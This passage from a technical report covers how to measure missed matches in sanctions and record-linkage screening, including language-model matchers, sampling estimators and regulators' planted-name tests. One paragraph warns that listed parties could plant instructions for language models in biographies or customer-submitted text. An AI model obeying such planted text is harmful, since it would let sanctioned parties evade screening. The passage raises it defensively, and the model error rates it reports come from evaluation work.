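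The reduction in false matches is a stronger result than the gain in true matches. That gain was 40% before Allen and Hatfield cleaned the text for the string methods. Simple changes, such as replacing "ltd" with "limited", reduced it to about 17%, and a better string method reduced it to 11%. Their thresholds, from 80 to 95, also disadvantaged the string methods, which lose many true matches as the threshold rises. A bank with enough staff to review the extra alerts could find more matches by using a lower threshold.

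The models' scores clustered near 0 and 100, so moving the threshold between 80 and 95 made little difference. Allen and Hatfield see this as an advantage, because a bank can choose a high threshold without losing many matches. But if a model scores a true match near 0, lowering the threshold slightly won't recover it.

The test left out personal names, because judging their transliterations was beyond its scope. It also covered only ten countries whose main languages use the Latin alphabet, while the most common languages of origin on the US lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. Its results therefore provide little evidence about the names that banks find hardest to match.

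The larger models are also slow, taking an average of 0.45 seconds per pair. At that rate, comparing a million customers with 5,000 list entries one pair at a time would take about 71 years. Allen and Hatfield therefore propose a cascade, in which a string method rejects pairs that score below 45, accepts those above 98 and sends the rest to a language model. In their test, this cut the running time by 45% with no loss of accuracy.

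Such a cascade would send the Zaytsev pair to the model, but the string method would reject Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens before they reached the model because the names share so few letters.

OpenSanctions also uses models only after ordinary name matching has proposed a pair. Its *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes one model acting as an analyst and another as a sceptical senior reviewer, with a person deciding when they disagree. In one case the first model proposed merging two records of a Chinese politician. The second disagreed because one record listed him as a delegate for Ningxia and the other for Gansu, and delegates represent a single province. The models also make mistakes, such as treating it as doubtful that a defence minister could later become prime minister.

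A language model deciding whether two records match relies on biographies and other free text, which the subjects of the records can sometimes influence. OpenSanctions expects somebody to eventually plant instructions for language models in an official biography. A customer could try the same in text they submit to a bank or an AI provider, so the matching program should treat that text as evidence and never as instructions.

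### Which models have been tested

The main tests cover different tasks and several generations of models:

| Study | Task | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Allen and Hatfield | Organisation names and addresses | Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 4 Scout |
| Smith and colleagues | Sanctions and political records | GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Gopal and colleagues | Names in different scripts | Small and mid-sized open models such as Qwen2.5-7B |
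| Han and colleagues | French company records | Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| Huyut | Clearing sanctions alerts | Open models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Gemma 4 31B |

None of these studies tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol or Claude Fable 5, which appear in the agent benchmarks described earlier. The cross-script results all come from older open models, so they don't establish whether a current commercial model has the same gap, or any gap.

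## Estimating missed matches from live records

The benchmark scores for language models come from pairs that analysts or software had already labelled. An operator's records have no such labels, and the true matches its check missed are somewhere among the pairs it rejected.

Suppose a company's software declares 2,000 matches, all of them correct, and rejects 1,000,000 pairs, 500 of which are true matches. A reviewer who checks 1,000 rejected pairs at random will find half a true match on average, and has a 61% chance of finding none. Larger files make the search harder. *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2017) points out that two files of n records each, without duplicates, have n × n possible pairs but at most n true matches.

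*Needle in a Haystack* (2020), by the same researchers, gives the amount of reviewing this requires. To estimate recall R with a standard error of w, an operator must review a simple random sample of about R(1 − R)/(w² × ε) pairs, where ε is the share of all pairs that match. If recall is 80%, a standard error of five percentage points requires a sample with about 64 true matches. That means reviewing 192,000 pairs if one pair in 3,000 matches, and 64 million if one in a million does.

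### Reviewing rejected pairs by score

Reviewers find more missed matches if they check the rejected pairs most likely to be matches. Smith, Gammon and colleagues (2016), in *Sampling Procedures for Assessing Accuracy of Record Linkage*, used software to repeat the linkage between the 2011 census of England and Wales and its follow-up survey, and treated the clerks' original decisions as correct. The software rejected just over 4 million pairs at its last stage, and 16,000 of them (0.40%) were true matches. Pairs just under the threshold were especially likely to be missed matches, as were pairs in which the census record gave no age or sex, or an age of 65 or over.

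*A simple sampling method for estimating the accuracy of large scale record linkage projects* (Boyd, Guiver and colleagues, 2016) divides scored pairs into batches by score, on both sides of the threshold. People then review a random sample from each batch. If 5% of the sample are true matches, the method assumes 5% of the whole batch are.

The company in the example doesn't know that it has missed 500 matches. It could split its rejected pairs into two batches and get these results:

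| Pairs | Number | Reviewed | True matches in sample | Estimated true matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared matches | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Rejected, near the threshold | 10,000 | 500 | 25 | 500 |
| Rejected, distant | 990,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 500 missed matches out of 2,500 true ones, a false-negative rate of 20%. The company should report the count as well as the rate, since a good rate can still mean many misses, as it did in *The Illusion of an Automated German Census*.

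Boyd and colleagues also give a formula for the sampling error. The variance of a batch's estimate is N²(1 − n/N) × p(1 − p)/(n − 1), where N is the size of the batch, n the number reviewed and p the share of those that are true matches. For the near batch, this gives a standard error of about 95, so the number of missed matches is probably between 310 and 690. For the distant batch, p is zero, so the formula gives an error of zero. A company that added up the two results would report a false-negative rate between 14% and 26%, a range that ignores the possibility of true matches among the 990,000 distant pairs.

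The rule of three gives a sounder limit. When reviewers find no matches in n randomly drawn pairs, the 95% upper limit on the share of true matches is about 3/n. If a share p of the distant pairs are true matches, the chance that 1,000 random ones include none is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. The limit is therefore 0.3% of the 990,000 distant pairs, or 2,970 missed matches. Adding the 500 missed near the threshold would make 3,470 missed and 2,000 found, a false-negative rate of 63%.

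A rate that high is unlikely because true matches usually become rarer as scores fall, but the review hasn't ruled it out. To lower the limit for the distant batch to 100 missed matches, reviewers would have to check 29,700 distant pairs and still find no true matches.

The rule of three also depends on reviewers recognising every true match they see. Boyd and colleagues tested their method on 495,369 synthetic records of 47,337 people. Seven reviewers judged 100 pairs from each of 31 batches. They slightly overestimated recall because they failed to recognise some true matches with low scores. Software that copied one reviewer's rules made the same error. If reviewers recognised only 80% of the true matches near the threshold, the 25 they found would represent about 31, and the estimate of missed matches would rise from 500 to 625.

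The opposite mistake, wrongly confirming a match, has a larger effect in the distant batch. Each reviewed pair there represents 990 others, so one such mistake would add 990 nonexistent missed matches to the estimate. A second reviewer should therefore check every match the first confirms, which takes little time because there are so few.

Smith, Gammon and colleagues recommend leaving out from the review pairs that are very unlikely to match, such as a man's record and a woman's. This is sensible for a census but riskier for a deny list. In their data, 0.29% of linked pairs had conflicting entries for sex, but only 0.22% of links were false, so some of the conflicting pairs must have been true matches. If nobody samples a group of pairs, the review gives no upper bound on the number of true matches in that group.

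### Spending the reviewers' time well

Neyman allocation assigns more reviews to batches that are large and contain a mix of matches and non-matches. It makes each batch's sample proportional to N × √(p(1 − p)), where N is the number of pairs in the batch and p is the share that are true matches. An operator doesn't know p before the review, so Thomson and Wray (2026), in *Pilot Samples for Estimation of Linkage Error*, propose estimating it from a pilot sample of about 30 pairs per batch. With the same total number of reviews, this gave a margin of error of 0.85%, compared with 0.93% when each batch was sampled in proportion to its size. Proportional sampling would need about 20% more reviews to reach the smaller margin.

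The operator should set a minimum sample for every batch, because the formula can fail when matches are rare. A pilot of 30 distant pairs would very probably contain no true match, and the formula would then set the distant batch's sample at zero.

Reviewers can also continue until they have found a fixed number of true matches. Smith, Gammon and colleagues calculate that stopping at about 102 gives a standard error of 10% of the estimate. They discuss this mainly for false matches, but the arithmetic is the same for missed ones. Near the threshold, where 5% of pairs are true matches, finding that many would take about 2,040 reviews, and among the distant pairs reviewers might never find enough.

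Importance sampling gives each pair its own chance of review, higher for more informative pairs, and then weights each reviewed pair by the inverse of that chance to remove the bias. Sampling by batch works similarly. In the example, a near pair has a 1 in 20 chance of review and counts as 20 pairs, while a distant pair has a 1 in 990 chance and counts as 990. If reviewers had found one true match in the distant sample, the estimate would have risen from 500 missed matches to 1,490, and the rate from 20% to 43%. When one find can change an estimate this much, the sample needs to be larger.

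OASIS, the method in Marchant and Rubinstein's 2017 paper, uses the matcher's scores to set each pair's initial chance of being selected for review, then adjusts those chances as reviewers label more pairs. In tests on public datasets with known answers, it needed up to 83% fewer labels for the same accuracy. The advantage was greatest when matches were rare and almost disappeared when half the pairs matched.

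OASIS gives every pair at least a small chance of review, because an estimate can converge to the wrong value if some pairs can never be reviewed. Blocking normally excludes the pairs it removes from review, so Marchant and Rubinstein warn of a "hidden bias" in estimates that use only the remaining pairs. Boyd and colleagues sample only pairs that remain after blocking, so their estimate has the same limitation.

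### Sampling whole entities

A reviewer can choose one customer and look for all of that customer's records, instead of judging random pairs. Binette, York and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms*, did this for PatentsView, a public database that groups US patents by inventor. They sampled 100 inventors by picking patent entries at random, so inventors with many patents were more likely to be included. Two staff members, working separately, started with the patents the software had grouped under each inventor, removed any that belonged to someone else and searched for missing ones.

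Finding all the records of each sampled person produces far more evidence than reviewing pairs. If a reviewer finds all 10 records of one person in a database of 1,000,010, they identify 45 true matches and 10 million non-matches, as Binette, Baek and colleagues (2024) calculate in *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems*. The operator can also reuse the sample to test its next matcher, whereas a sample of pairs chosen using one matcher's scores may be poorly suited to testing another.

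People with more records are more likely to be in the sample, so the calculation corrects for this by dividing each person's pair counts by their number of records. Suppose the sample contains two customers. One is the earlier customer whose five records the software split into a group of three and a group of two, finding four of the ten true pairs. The other has two records, which the software linked correctly. The corrected totals are 4/5 + 1/2 = 1.3 pairs found and 10/5 + 1/2 = 2.5 true pairs, so estimated recall is 52%. Without the correction, it would be 5/11, or 45%.

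The samples from the two PatentsView staff members gave recall estimates of 95% and 96%, with standard errors of about one percentage point. Binette, York and colleagues warn that these estimates may be slightly too high, because the staff began with the software's groups and probably didn't find every missing patent. The two estimates agree closely, but both could still be too high because the staff members used the same search tools. The researchers suggest surveying inventors to check the results. A company could similarly ask some customers which accounts are theirs, though a customer who is hiding an account will not mention it.

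A small sample can also make a matcher look perfect. Binette, Baek and colleagues tested their method on 10,000 synthetic records, in which 1,000 people had two records each and 8,000 had one. The matcher's true recall was 97%. Some samples of 200 people contained no missed match, and for those the method estimated recall at 100% with a standard deviation of zero.

A sample of 200 people would often contain no missed matches. Only about 40 of them would have a second record, and the chance that the matcher found all 40 is about 30%. With 400 people in the sample, the chance of no missed matches falls to 9%, and with 800 to less than 1%. Binette, Baek and colleagues found that they needed 400 to 800 people for reasonably reliable confidence intervals. By the rule of three, if the matcher missed none of 40 true matches, its false-negative rate could still be about 7.5%.

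When staff find all of a person's records, they can also see why the software missed one. At PatentsView, common causes were abbreviated middle names, hyphens and reversed name order. The F-score differed by about five percentage points between inventors whose names software classified as Asian or Pacific Islander and other inventors. This estimate is uncertain, but any such difference would not have been visible in an overall recall figure.

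Entity sampling works well for checking whether a company has connected all of each customer's accounts. It is less efficient for screening against a long list. If a deny list has 5,000 entries and only 50 of those parties are customers, a random sample of 100 entries will include one customer on average. For a protection list with a few dozen names, staff can search for everyone on it instead of sampling.

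### Adding up match probabilities

Some matchers give each pair a probability of being a match. An operator can then estimate the number of missed matches by adding up the probabilities of the rejected pairs. In the example, if the probabilities average 5% for the 10,000 near pairs and one in 100,000 for the 990,000 distant pairs, the expected number of missed matches is 500 + 9.9, or about 510. This takes almost no work, and nobody has to review any pairs.

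The total is reliable only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the pairs with a probability of 5% are matches. The Zaytsev pair shows how calibration can fail. The model that counted the pair's two name differences as separate evidence put the odds of a match at 1 to 650. If a company rejected 1,000 similar pairs and 100 were true matches, the model's probabilities would add up to only about 1.5 missed matches. The estimate would be too low because it relies on the same wrong assumption that caused the misses. Treating the two names as one comparison, which gave odds of 1 to 81, would raise the estimate only to about 12.

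An operator can test calibration by having people review some rejected pairs, but this works best where matches are fairly common. If reviewers find 25 true matches among 500 near pairs, that supports a predicted rate of 5%. Finding none among 1,000 distant pairs is consistent with the predicted rate of one in 100,000, but also with a rate 300 times as high.

Scheuren, Valliant and Winglee (2005), in *A case study in record linkage*, note that existing ways of estimating linkage errors can give different results. They propose SimRate, which generates a large set of simulated pairs from the patterns of agreement in matched and unmatched pairs, then scores them under the operator's rules. If the matched pairs come only from an earlier linkage, the simulation will contain too few pairs with the patterns that the earlier linkage missed.

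Matchers that don't produce probabilities, including some commercial language models, need other methods. A more recent method, from Robach and colleagues, adds synthetic records that belong to nobody, so any link to one of them must be false. It works with any matcher but estimates only false matches, because a record with no true match can't have a missed one. To measure missed matches this way, an operator would have to plant records that do have a true match.

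### Estimating what blocking lost

Blocking losses are hard to estimate because the pairs that blocking separates never get a score. *Adaptive Graph Refinement and Label Propagation with LLMs for Cost-Effective Entity Resolution* (2026) tested four blocking methods on two datasets with known answers. Many true matches ended up in separate blocks even when the methods placed each record in several blocks. Software can report such losses only if it has the correct answers. *BlockingPy* (2025), a blocking package, calculates recall after the user supplies the correct groups, which an operator with live records doesn't have.

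Published estimates for real files are rare. In *Estimating the false negatives due to blocking in record linkage*, Dasylva and Goussanou cite a list of 176,000 business records that contained an estimated 3,219 duplicate pairs. Blocking kept an estimated 3,050 of them and lost the other 169, or 5.25%.

To combine such an estimate with a review of the scored pairs, an operator can multiply the shares of true matches kept at each step. If the company in the example lost 5.25% of its true matches in blocking and 20% of the rest afterwards, its recall would be 0.9475 × 0.80, or about 76%. Its false-negative rate would be about 24%, and it would have missed about 639 matches instead of 500.

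Dasylva and Goussanou propose a way to estimate how many matches blocking misses, without reviewers or labelled pairs. It applies when an operator links a file to a complete register and neither contains duplicates, so every record in the file has exactly one true match. The operator counts each record's neighbours, which are the register entries that blocking pairs it with. If a record has no neighbours, blocking must have missed its match. A single neighbour could be the match or an unrelated entry in the same block.

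The model treats a record's neighbours as its true partner, if blocking kept it, plus a random number of strangers. In the simplest version, every record has the same chance q of losing its partner and the same average number λ of strangers. The model then predicts that:

- the share of records with no neighbours is q × e^(−λ);
- the average number of neighbours is (1 − q) + λ.

Dasylva and Goussanou tested this on the accounts of 63,155 people who had each opened two to apply for Canadian government jobs. Blocking required the same partial birth date and the same Soundex code for the given name or surname. Records had an average of 1.105 neighbours, and 1,659 records (2.63%) had none. With these two figures, the equations give q = 3.0% and λ = 0.135.

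The researchers could check their estimates because the accounts also had a unique identifier. Blocking had lost 1,784 matches, or 2.82%. The model, fitted by expectation–maximisation with one, two or three groups of records, gave estimates between 2.98% and 3.03%. Of the lost matches, 125 were among records that had at least one neighbour, so counting only the records without neighbours would have missed them.

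This method can count missed matches that no human reviewer could recognise. If every person has a matching record in the register, a record without neighbours is a missed match, even if the names on the two records have nothing in common. According to Binette, Baek and colleagues, Statistics Canada has used this method to set the threshold for linking its 2021 census of agriculture to the census of population.

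The same assumption makes the method unsuitable for most deny lists, because nearly all customers are absent from the list and having no neighbours is normal. The method would suit a company whose agent checks staff accounts against a personnel register, if the register is complete. Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu (2021), in *Measuring the undercoverage of two data sources with a nearly perfect coverage*, simulated lists that each covered 95% of a population. In one scenario, blocking lost 2.9% of the true matches. The complete-register method would have estimated the loss at about 8%, because it would have counted people missing from the list as failed matches.

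The method also requires a blocking rule that decides on each pair of records separately. An operator whose search always returns the three nearest entries needs another method, because no record can then have zero neighbours.

### Comparing two matchers

Capture–recapture was first used to count animals that can't all be caught at once. An operator can use it to estimate the total number of true matches by running two matchers on the same records. Suppose matcher A finds 80 true matches, matcher B finds 60, and 48 are found by both. A found 48 of B's 60 matches, which suggests that A's recall is 80%. If A's 80 matches are 80% of the total, there are 100 true matches.

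The estimated total number of matches is A × B / both, where A and B are the numbers each matcher found and "both" is the number they had in common. Here that is 80 × 60 / 48 = 100. Together the matchers found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different matches, so about 8 were missed by both. The usual approximate formula gives the total a standard error of about 4, so the 95% confidence interval for the number missed by both is roughly 0 to 16.

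Dasylva and colleagues list the method's assumptions, some of which are easy to meet here. The files stay the same if both matchers use one copy, and record numbers show exactly which pairs both matchers found. Staff must also remove false matches before counting. If 8 of A's 80 matches were false and B had found none of them, the correct estimate would be 72 × 60 / 48, or 90.

The difficult assumption is that the matchers miss pairs independently. Suppose there are 130 true matches, and 30 of them involve aliases that neither matcher can connect. Of the remaining 100, one matcher finds 80 and the other finds 60, with 48 in common. The formula estimates 100 true matches and 8 missed, but the matchers have actually missed 38. Their combined recall is 71%, but the operator would report 92%.

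Less extreme shared weaknesses also lower the estimate. If both matchers find the easy pairs and miss most of the hard ones, their matches overlap more than they would by chance. With 56 matches in common instead of 48, the formula gives about 86 true matches, with fewer than 2 missed by both. If there were really 100, both matchers would have missed the same 16. The operator should be wary of very high agreement, especially between matchers that use the same fields.

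Matchers that use different techniques aren't necessarily independent. The string method and the embedding model that Gupta tested each found fewer than 5% of the links between companies with unrelated names. A better pairing might be a name matcher and one that uses phone numbers or payment details, but these can still be dependent. The estimate will again be too low if customers with complete records are easier for both to match, and too high if each matcher finds mostly the pairs that the other misses.

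Dasylva and colleagues simulated one million people, drew two lists from them and added typing errors. They used two linkage rules with the same blocking step, and the overlap between the rules' results, to estimate how many people on one list were also on the other. The estimate was 3.3% too low when blocking lost 2.9% of the true matches, and 0.8% too low when it lost 0.7%. Neither rule could find the matches that blocking had removed, so the calculation treated those people as absent from the other list. An operator that wants the estimate to include blocking losses has to give each matcher its own blocking rule.

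An operator can also estimate missed matches separately for groups that differ in difficulty, such as names originally written in a non-Latin script and other names, then add the estimates. This reduces the error if the pairs within each group are about equally easy to match. It doesn't help with a group whose matches neither matcher can find.

The five methods cover different parts of the total:

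| Method | Missed matches it includes | Missed matches it leaves out | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing rejected pairs by score | Scored pairs that reviewers recognise | Pairs that blocking removed; aliases that reviewers don't recognise | No finds in a large batch, or a single find that changes the total |
| Sampling whole entities | Any record that the reviewers' search turns up, even if blocking had separated it | Records that the search tools can't find | Recall of 100% with zero error |
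| Adding up match probabilities | Scored pairs with realistic probabilities | Pairs that blocking removed; true matches with probabilities close to zero | More true matches in a review than the model predicts |
| Counting neighbours | Blocking losses, including unrecognisable pairs | Matches lost after blocking | An incomplete register, duplicates, or a search that always returns candidates |
| Comparing two matchers | Pairs that at least one matcher could find | Pairs that neither matcher can find | Very high overlap, or a shared blocking step |

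## Measuring missed matches with planted test cases

Most methods for estimating missed matches in live records need some true matches, and many operators have never found one. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's review *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) reports that 95% of firms with automated or repeat screening had not identified a single true sanctions match among their clients since 2022. Most of these firms may have no sanctioned clients, but a firm whose screening had failed completely would also report no matches.

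An operator can measure missed matches by planting test cases. It takes parties from the list, invents customer records for them under altered names, and runs those records through the check. Because the operator knows that each record should match, it can count the misses directly.

### Building the test

1. Draw parties at random from the list.
2. Write a customer record for each, using one type of variant, such as a typing error, a dropped middle name or another transliteration.
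3. Enter the records where real ones enter, and let them go through every step up to the final decision.
4. Note the step at which the system loses each record.
5. Count the misses by variant type and by step.

The test also needs people who are not on the list, including namesakes, because a check that flagged every customer would miss nobody.

Counting missed test cases by the step where they failed shows what to repair. The FCA tested how firms' systems import names from the UK Sanctions List and found that some excluded one-word names, or names containing digits, by default. Some long names exceeded a character limit and failed without raising an alert. In other cases, a title such as "Dr" lowered the match score below the threshold. Allen and Hatfield could not have found such faults because they gave their matchers ready-made pairs.

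A test environment can hide faults too. The FCA describes a wholesale bank where a data feed between two internal systems failed, leaving some transactions unscreened for an extended period without routine monitoring picking it up. A test with its own data feed could have passed throughout, whereas planted records in the live feed would have failed to raise their alerts, revealing the fault. Staff must be able to remove planted records before anyone reports them to the authorities, but reviewers shouldn't know which cases are planted, or they may handle them more carefully than usual.

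Testers should not write variants using the same rules as the check. If a tester creates Turkish spellings from the same conversion table that the software uses to reverse them, the software will find them all. Allen and Hatfield used GPT-4o to write their variants, so to keep the test independent they left it out of the models they compared in their main results. They requested about 25 strings at a time so that people could review them.

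By the rule of three, no misses in 300 independent cases supports a miss rate below about 1%, and a rate below 0.1% takes 3,000. Each miss that the test finds raises the number of cases required:

| Misses found | Cases needed to support a rate below 1% | Cases needed to support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

An operator that wants the 1% assurance for each of six variant types needs at least 1,800 cases. Ten spellings of each of 30 names don't count as 300 independent cases, because software that can't handle a name may miss all ten of its spellings.

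### Huyut's test of a whole screening process

Huyut's November 2026 study, the source of the earlier figures on Turkish spellings, was a test of this kind. Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, pre-registered his hypotheses and methods before running any model on the study data. He screened 12,200 synthetic customers against 7,103 list entries.

Of these customers, 1,200 were listed persons, divided equally among six name types. In each group, half had a birth date that matched the list and half had one with a minor discrepancy, such as a swapped day and month. The remaining 11,000 were innocent, including namesakes with birth dates at least five years from any listed date, and people who shared a listed person's birth date but had a different, similar-looking surname.

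The first stage searched the list for each customer's name, with fuzzy matching alone and then with embeddings added:

| Name type (200 people each) | Found by fuzzy matching | Found with embeddings added |
|---|---|---|
| Exact listed name | 100% | 100% |
| Listed alias | 100% | 100% |
| Changed word order or dropped part | 100% | 100% |
| Typing errors | 99% | 99.5% |
| Turkish romanisation of a Cyrillic name | 90.5% | 96% |
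| Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name | 69% | 74% |
| All | 93.1% | 94.9% |

Fuzzy matching missed 83 of the 1,200 people, and 62 of those had a Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name. The perfect score on aliases is weaker evidence than it looks, because Huyut took the aliases from the list entries the software was searching.

In the second stage, three open models, which a bank can run on its own computers, reviewed the alerts under a written policy. A model could dismiss an alert only on clear evidence that the customer was somebody else. Either the customer's birth date had to differ by more than a minor discrepancy from every listed date, or the name had to be a different name rather than another spelling. The model had to send every other alert to a human investigator.

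For comparison, Huyut wrote a simple rule that dismissed an alert if the dates conflicted and otherwise passed it on if the fuzzy name score was high enough. With fuzzy matching alone, the rule sent 298 innocent customers to investigators, while DeepSeek sent 206, Qwen 86 and Gemma 7. The models did better because they could recognise a different surname, whereas the rule had only a similarity score.

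Those savings came with some missed matches. Of the 1,117 listed persons who had raised an alert, the models failed to pass on between 1.5% and 2.2%. Adding these to the people lost in the search gives the miss rate for the whole process:

| Reviewer | Lost in search | Lost in review | Total missed, of 1,200 | Total missed with embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date-and-score rule | 83 | 20 | 103 (8.6%) | 101 (8.4%) |
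| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83 | 21 | 104 (8.7%) | 82 (6.8%) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 83 | 25 | 108 (9.0%) | 87 (7.3%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83 | 17 | 100 (8.3%) | 80 (6.7%) |

An operator that tested only the models would have reported a miss rate of about 2%, when the whole process missed 8% to 9%. Roughly four-fifths of the misses happened before a case reached a model. These totals assume that the human investigators made no mistakes, because the test stopped when a case reached them.

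Testing the stages together also showed that the rule blocked most of the gain from embeddings. Embeddings produced alerts for 22 more listed persons, but the rule sent only two more people to an investigator than before. It dismissed alerts with low fuzzy-matching scores, and embeddings are useful precisely because they catch names that score low. When the models reviewed the alerts instead, 20 to 22 more people reached an investigator.

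### An error in the test data

Huyut's main safety hypothesis was that no model's miss rate for listed persons would exceed the rule's by more than two percentage points. All three models passed. They missed 1.5% to 2.2% of listed persons and the rule missed 1.8%, so the models looked about as good as the rule.

But the rule should not have missed anyone. With fuzzy matching alone, every alert had a high enough name score, so the rule could dismiss an alert only for a date conflict. Huyut had meant to give every listed person a compatible date. He traced the misses to the program that generated the customers. To create a minor discrepancy, it sometimes changed one digit of the day. If the result was 0 or above 28, the program set the day to 18. A listed birth date of 30 May could therefore become 18 May, which the policy treats as a conflict.

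The fault affected 21 customers, 20 of whom had raised an alert. The rule correctly dismissed all 20 alerts under the policy, but the scoring counted each dismissal as a miss. The models forwarded nearly all of the alerts, against the policy, and the scoring counted those as correct.

Without these customers, the rule missed nobody and the models missed 1.6% to 2.2%. The upper confidence limits on the difference were between 2.5 and 3.2 percentage points, so no model met the two-point margin. The lower limits were all above zero, which is reasonable evidence that the models miss more listed persons than the rule does. Huyut reports both analyses, but he did the second after seeing the results and did not rerun the models on corrected data.

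In his pilot, two faulty customers had also given the rule a miss rate of 1.8%, but he did not investigate. Anyone building such a test can include a simple rule whose correct score they know in advance, and find the cause of any difference from that score before the main run.

The models' remaining misses had different causes. DeepSeek mostly treated minor date discrepancies as conflicts, contrary to the policy. Gemma more often judged reordered or mistyped names to be different names. In 17 of Qwen's 24 misses, its assessment of the name and date was correct and gave no ground for dismissing the alert, but it dismissed the alert anyway.

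A program can catch such contradictions by comparing the stated assessments with the decision. If it sent every contradictory case to an investigator, Qwen's misses would fall from 24 to 7 of the 1,097 unaffected people. Huyut also suggests, but didn't test, using a rule for the dates and a model only for the names. Based on the models' stated reasons, this could prevent up to 18 of DeepSeek's 21 misses but only 6 of Gemma's 17.

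### How the mix of cases changes the average

The search's overall recall of 93.1% is an average over six name types with equal numbers of people, and a real bank's listed customers are unlikely to be split evenly among those types. To estimate recall for another population, an operator can multiply the recall for each type by that type's share of the population and add the results. If half the listed customers used their exact listed names and half used Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names, fuzzy matching would find 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 69%, or 84.5%, and miss 15.5%, which is more than twice the overall miss rate of 6.9%.

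Reweighting doesn't remove the sampling error. The 69% comes from 200 people and has a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 75%, so the 84.5% could plausibly be anything from 81% to 88%.

The measured miss rate also depends on how many test cases have a birth date discrepancy. One of Huyut's other rules passed on an alert only if the birth date matched exactly. It missed 49.1% of the listed persons who had raised an alert, mostly because he gave half of them a date discrepancy. If 5% of real listed customers had one, the rule would miss about 5%.

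Changing the share of people with a date discrepancy can change which model looks best. Gemma missed the fewest people in the test, but its misses were split almost evenly between people with and without a discrepancy, while 20 of DeepSeek's 21 misses were people with one. If only 5% of listed customers had a discrepancy, DeepSeek would miss about 0.35% of all listed customers and Gemma about 1.4%. This reversal depends on small numbers, since DeepSeek missed one person with matching dates and Gemma missed eight.

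An operator seldom knows how much weight to give each variant type, because it can't examine the listed customers it has missed. Its ordinary customers are an imperfect guide, and so is the list, which includes many people who will never approach the operator. Reporting recall for each variant type lets readers apply their own weights. An operator that also wants a single figure could calculate it for several plausible sets of weights and report the range.

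### What regulators found with altered names

Financial regulators have run similar tests on real firms' systems for several years. In September 2020, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates tested 30 institutions, first with listed names as written and then with versions altered by software. Its *Sanctions Screening Testing Thematic Review* (2021) gives global benchmarks for name screening of 97.5% for exact names and 90.6% for altered ones, but does not publish the institutions' scores.

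The Nordic regulators published more. In Norway, Finanstilsynet's *Rapport fra tematilsyn om sanksjonsscreening* (2023) covers 20 banks, which it tested before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In Sweden, Finansinspektionen's *In-depth analysis of banks’ systems for sanctions screening* (2024) gave 19 banks a file of 5,000 listed names. Their results for customer screening were as follows:

| Test | Exact names found | Altered names found |
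|---|---|---|
| Norway, most widely used system | 84.9% | 37.6% |
| Norway, other systems | 85.3% | 67.4% |
| Sweden, average per system | 86.3% | 63.9% |
| Sweden, weighted by business relationships | 91.9% | 74.2% |

The results in every row are well below the global benchmarks for altered names. But the later benchmarks come from about 75 institutions that subscribe to the test supplier's service and run such tests regularly, so they have had more practice than most. Finansinspektionen warns against a direct comparison, though the Norwegian regulator did measure each bank against the benchmark.

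Sweden's figures also show the effect of reweighting. Recall on altered names rises by about ten percentage points when each bank is weighted by its number of business relationships, because larger banks generally had better systems. Individual systems varied very widely, with the best finding 96.1% of altered names and the worst 5.0%. For exact names, the median system found 99.3%, so a few very poor results explain most of the gap between the 86.3% average and a near-perfect score.

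Four of the weakest banks, which all used the same product, disputed their results. On average, they had found 55.5% of exact names and 27.8% of altered ones. They objected that their system could screen only registered customers, and that the test file didn't separate first names from surnames as registration required. If they are right, their scores partly reflect the format of the file. Entering the cases through the ordinary registration process would have settled the question.

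Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA, tested sanctions screening at 17 firms in 2025, using records with changes such as a missing letter or a different birth date. According to its *Thematic review concerning sanctions screening* (2026), seven firms did well on altered names in customer screening, and five did well in transaction screening. Firms that had outsourced system maintenance did worse than the others. Eight firms had a system that detected names on Finland's own asset-freezing list poorly or not at all.

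The Finnish test included only nine names from that national list. That is far too few to show that a system works, since one that found all nine could still have a miss rate of 28%, but it is enough to expose a complete failure. If the cases were independent, a system that normally found 90% of names would miss all nine about once in a billion tests, so a system that finds none of them has probably never loaded the list.

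In the UK, the FCA reports that 90% of "alerts raised during testing" correctly identified the sanctioned party when names matched exactly, and 75% when the spelling differed slightly. Taken literally, these are percentages of alerts, so they would be closer to precision than to recall. The FCA may have meant the percentage of test names that the systems found, but this isn't clear from the wording, so the figures aren't comparable with the Nordic ones.

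Results elsewhere are less detailed. In Latvia, Latvijas Banka (2024) assessed 45 screening systems at 22 institutions and found them generally effective, but asked for better screening of altered data. The Dutch central bank, DNB, reported in November 2026 that two-thirds of the institutions it had examined performed satisfactorily, while the other third missed too many sanctioned names and transactions.

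The percentages are hard to compare between countries because the summaries don't give recall separately for each kind of alteration. A test made up mostly of missing hyphens would produce higher scores than one made up of transliterations. The Swedish and Finnish tests also measured only what the automated systems flagged, not what staff did next. The FCA found that poor handling of alerts was a common cause of suspected breaches. In one case, analysts under pressure to meet internal targets bypassed mandatory escalation and missed a connection to a sanctioned shipowner.

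### People the test cannot represent

Planted cases measure recall only for the kinds of variant testers thought to plant. A tester can copy an alias from the list, as Huyut did, but can't plant one that nobody has recorded. Suppose a check finds 93% of planted cases, but one in ten listed customers uses an unrecorded alias that the check never matches. Its real recall is then at most 0.9 × 93%, or about 84%, and a larger test would still give 93%.

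Tests of ownership checks have the same limit. An operator can plant a subsidiary of a listed company and see whether the check traces it to its parent, but only if the parent is on record. In some suspected breaches that the FCA reviewed, firms could have identified the link to a sanctioned person only through new outside intelligence. A check could trace every recorded owner correctly and still miss every customer with a link of that kind.

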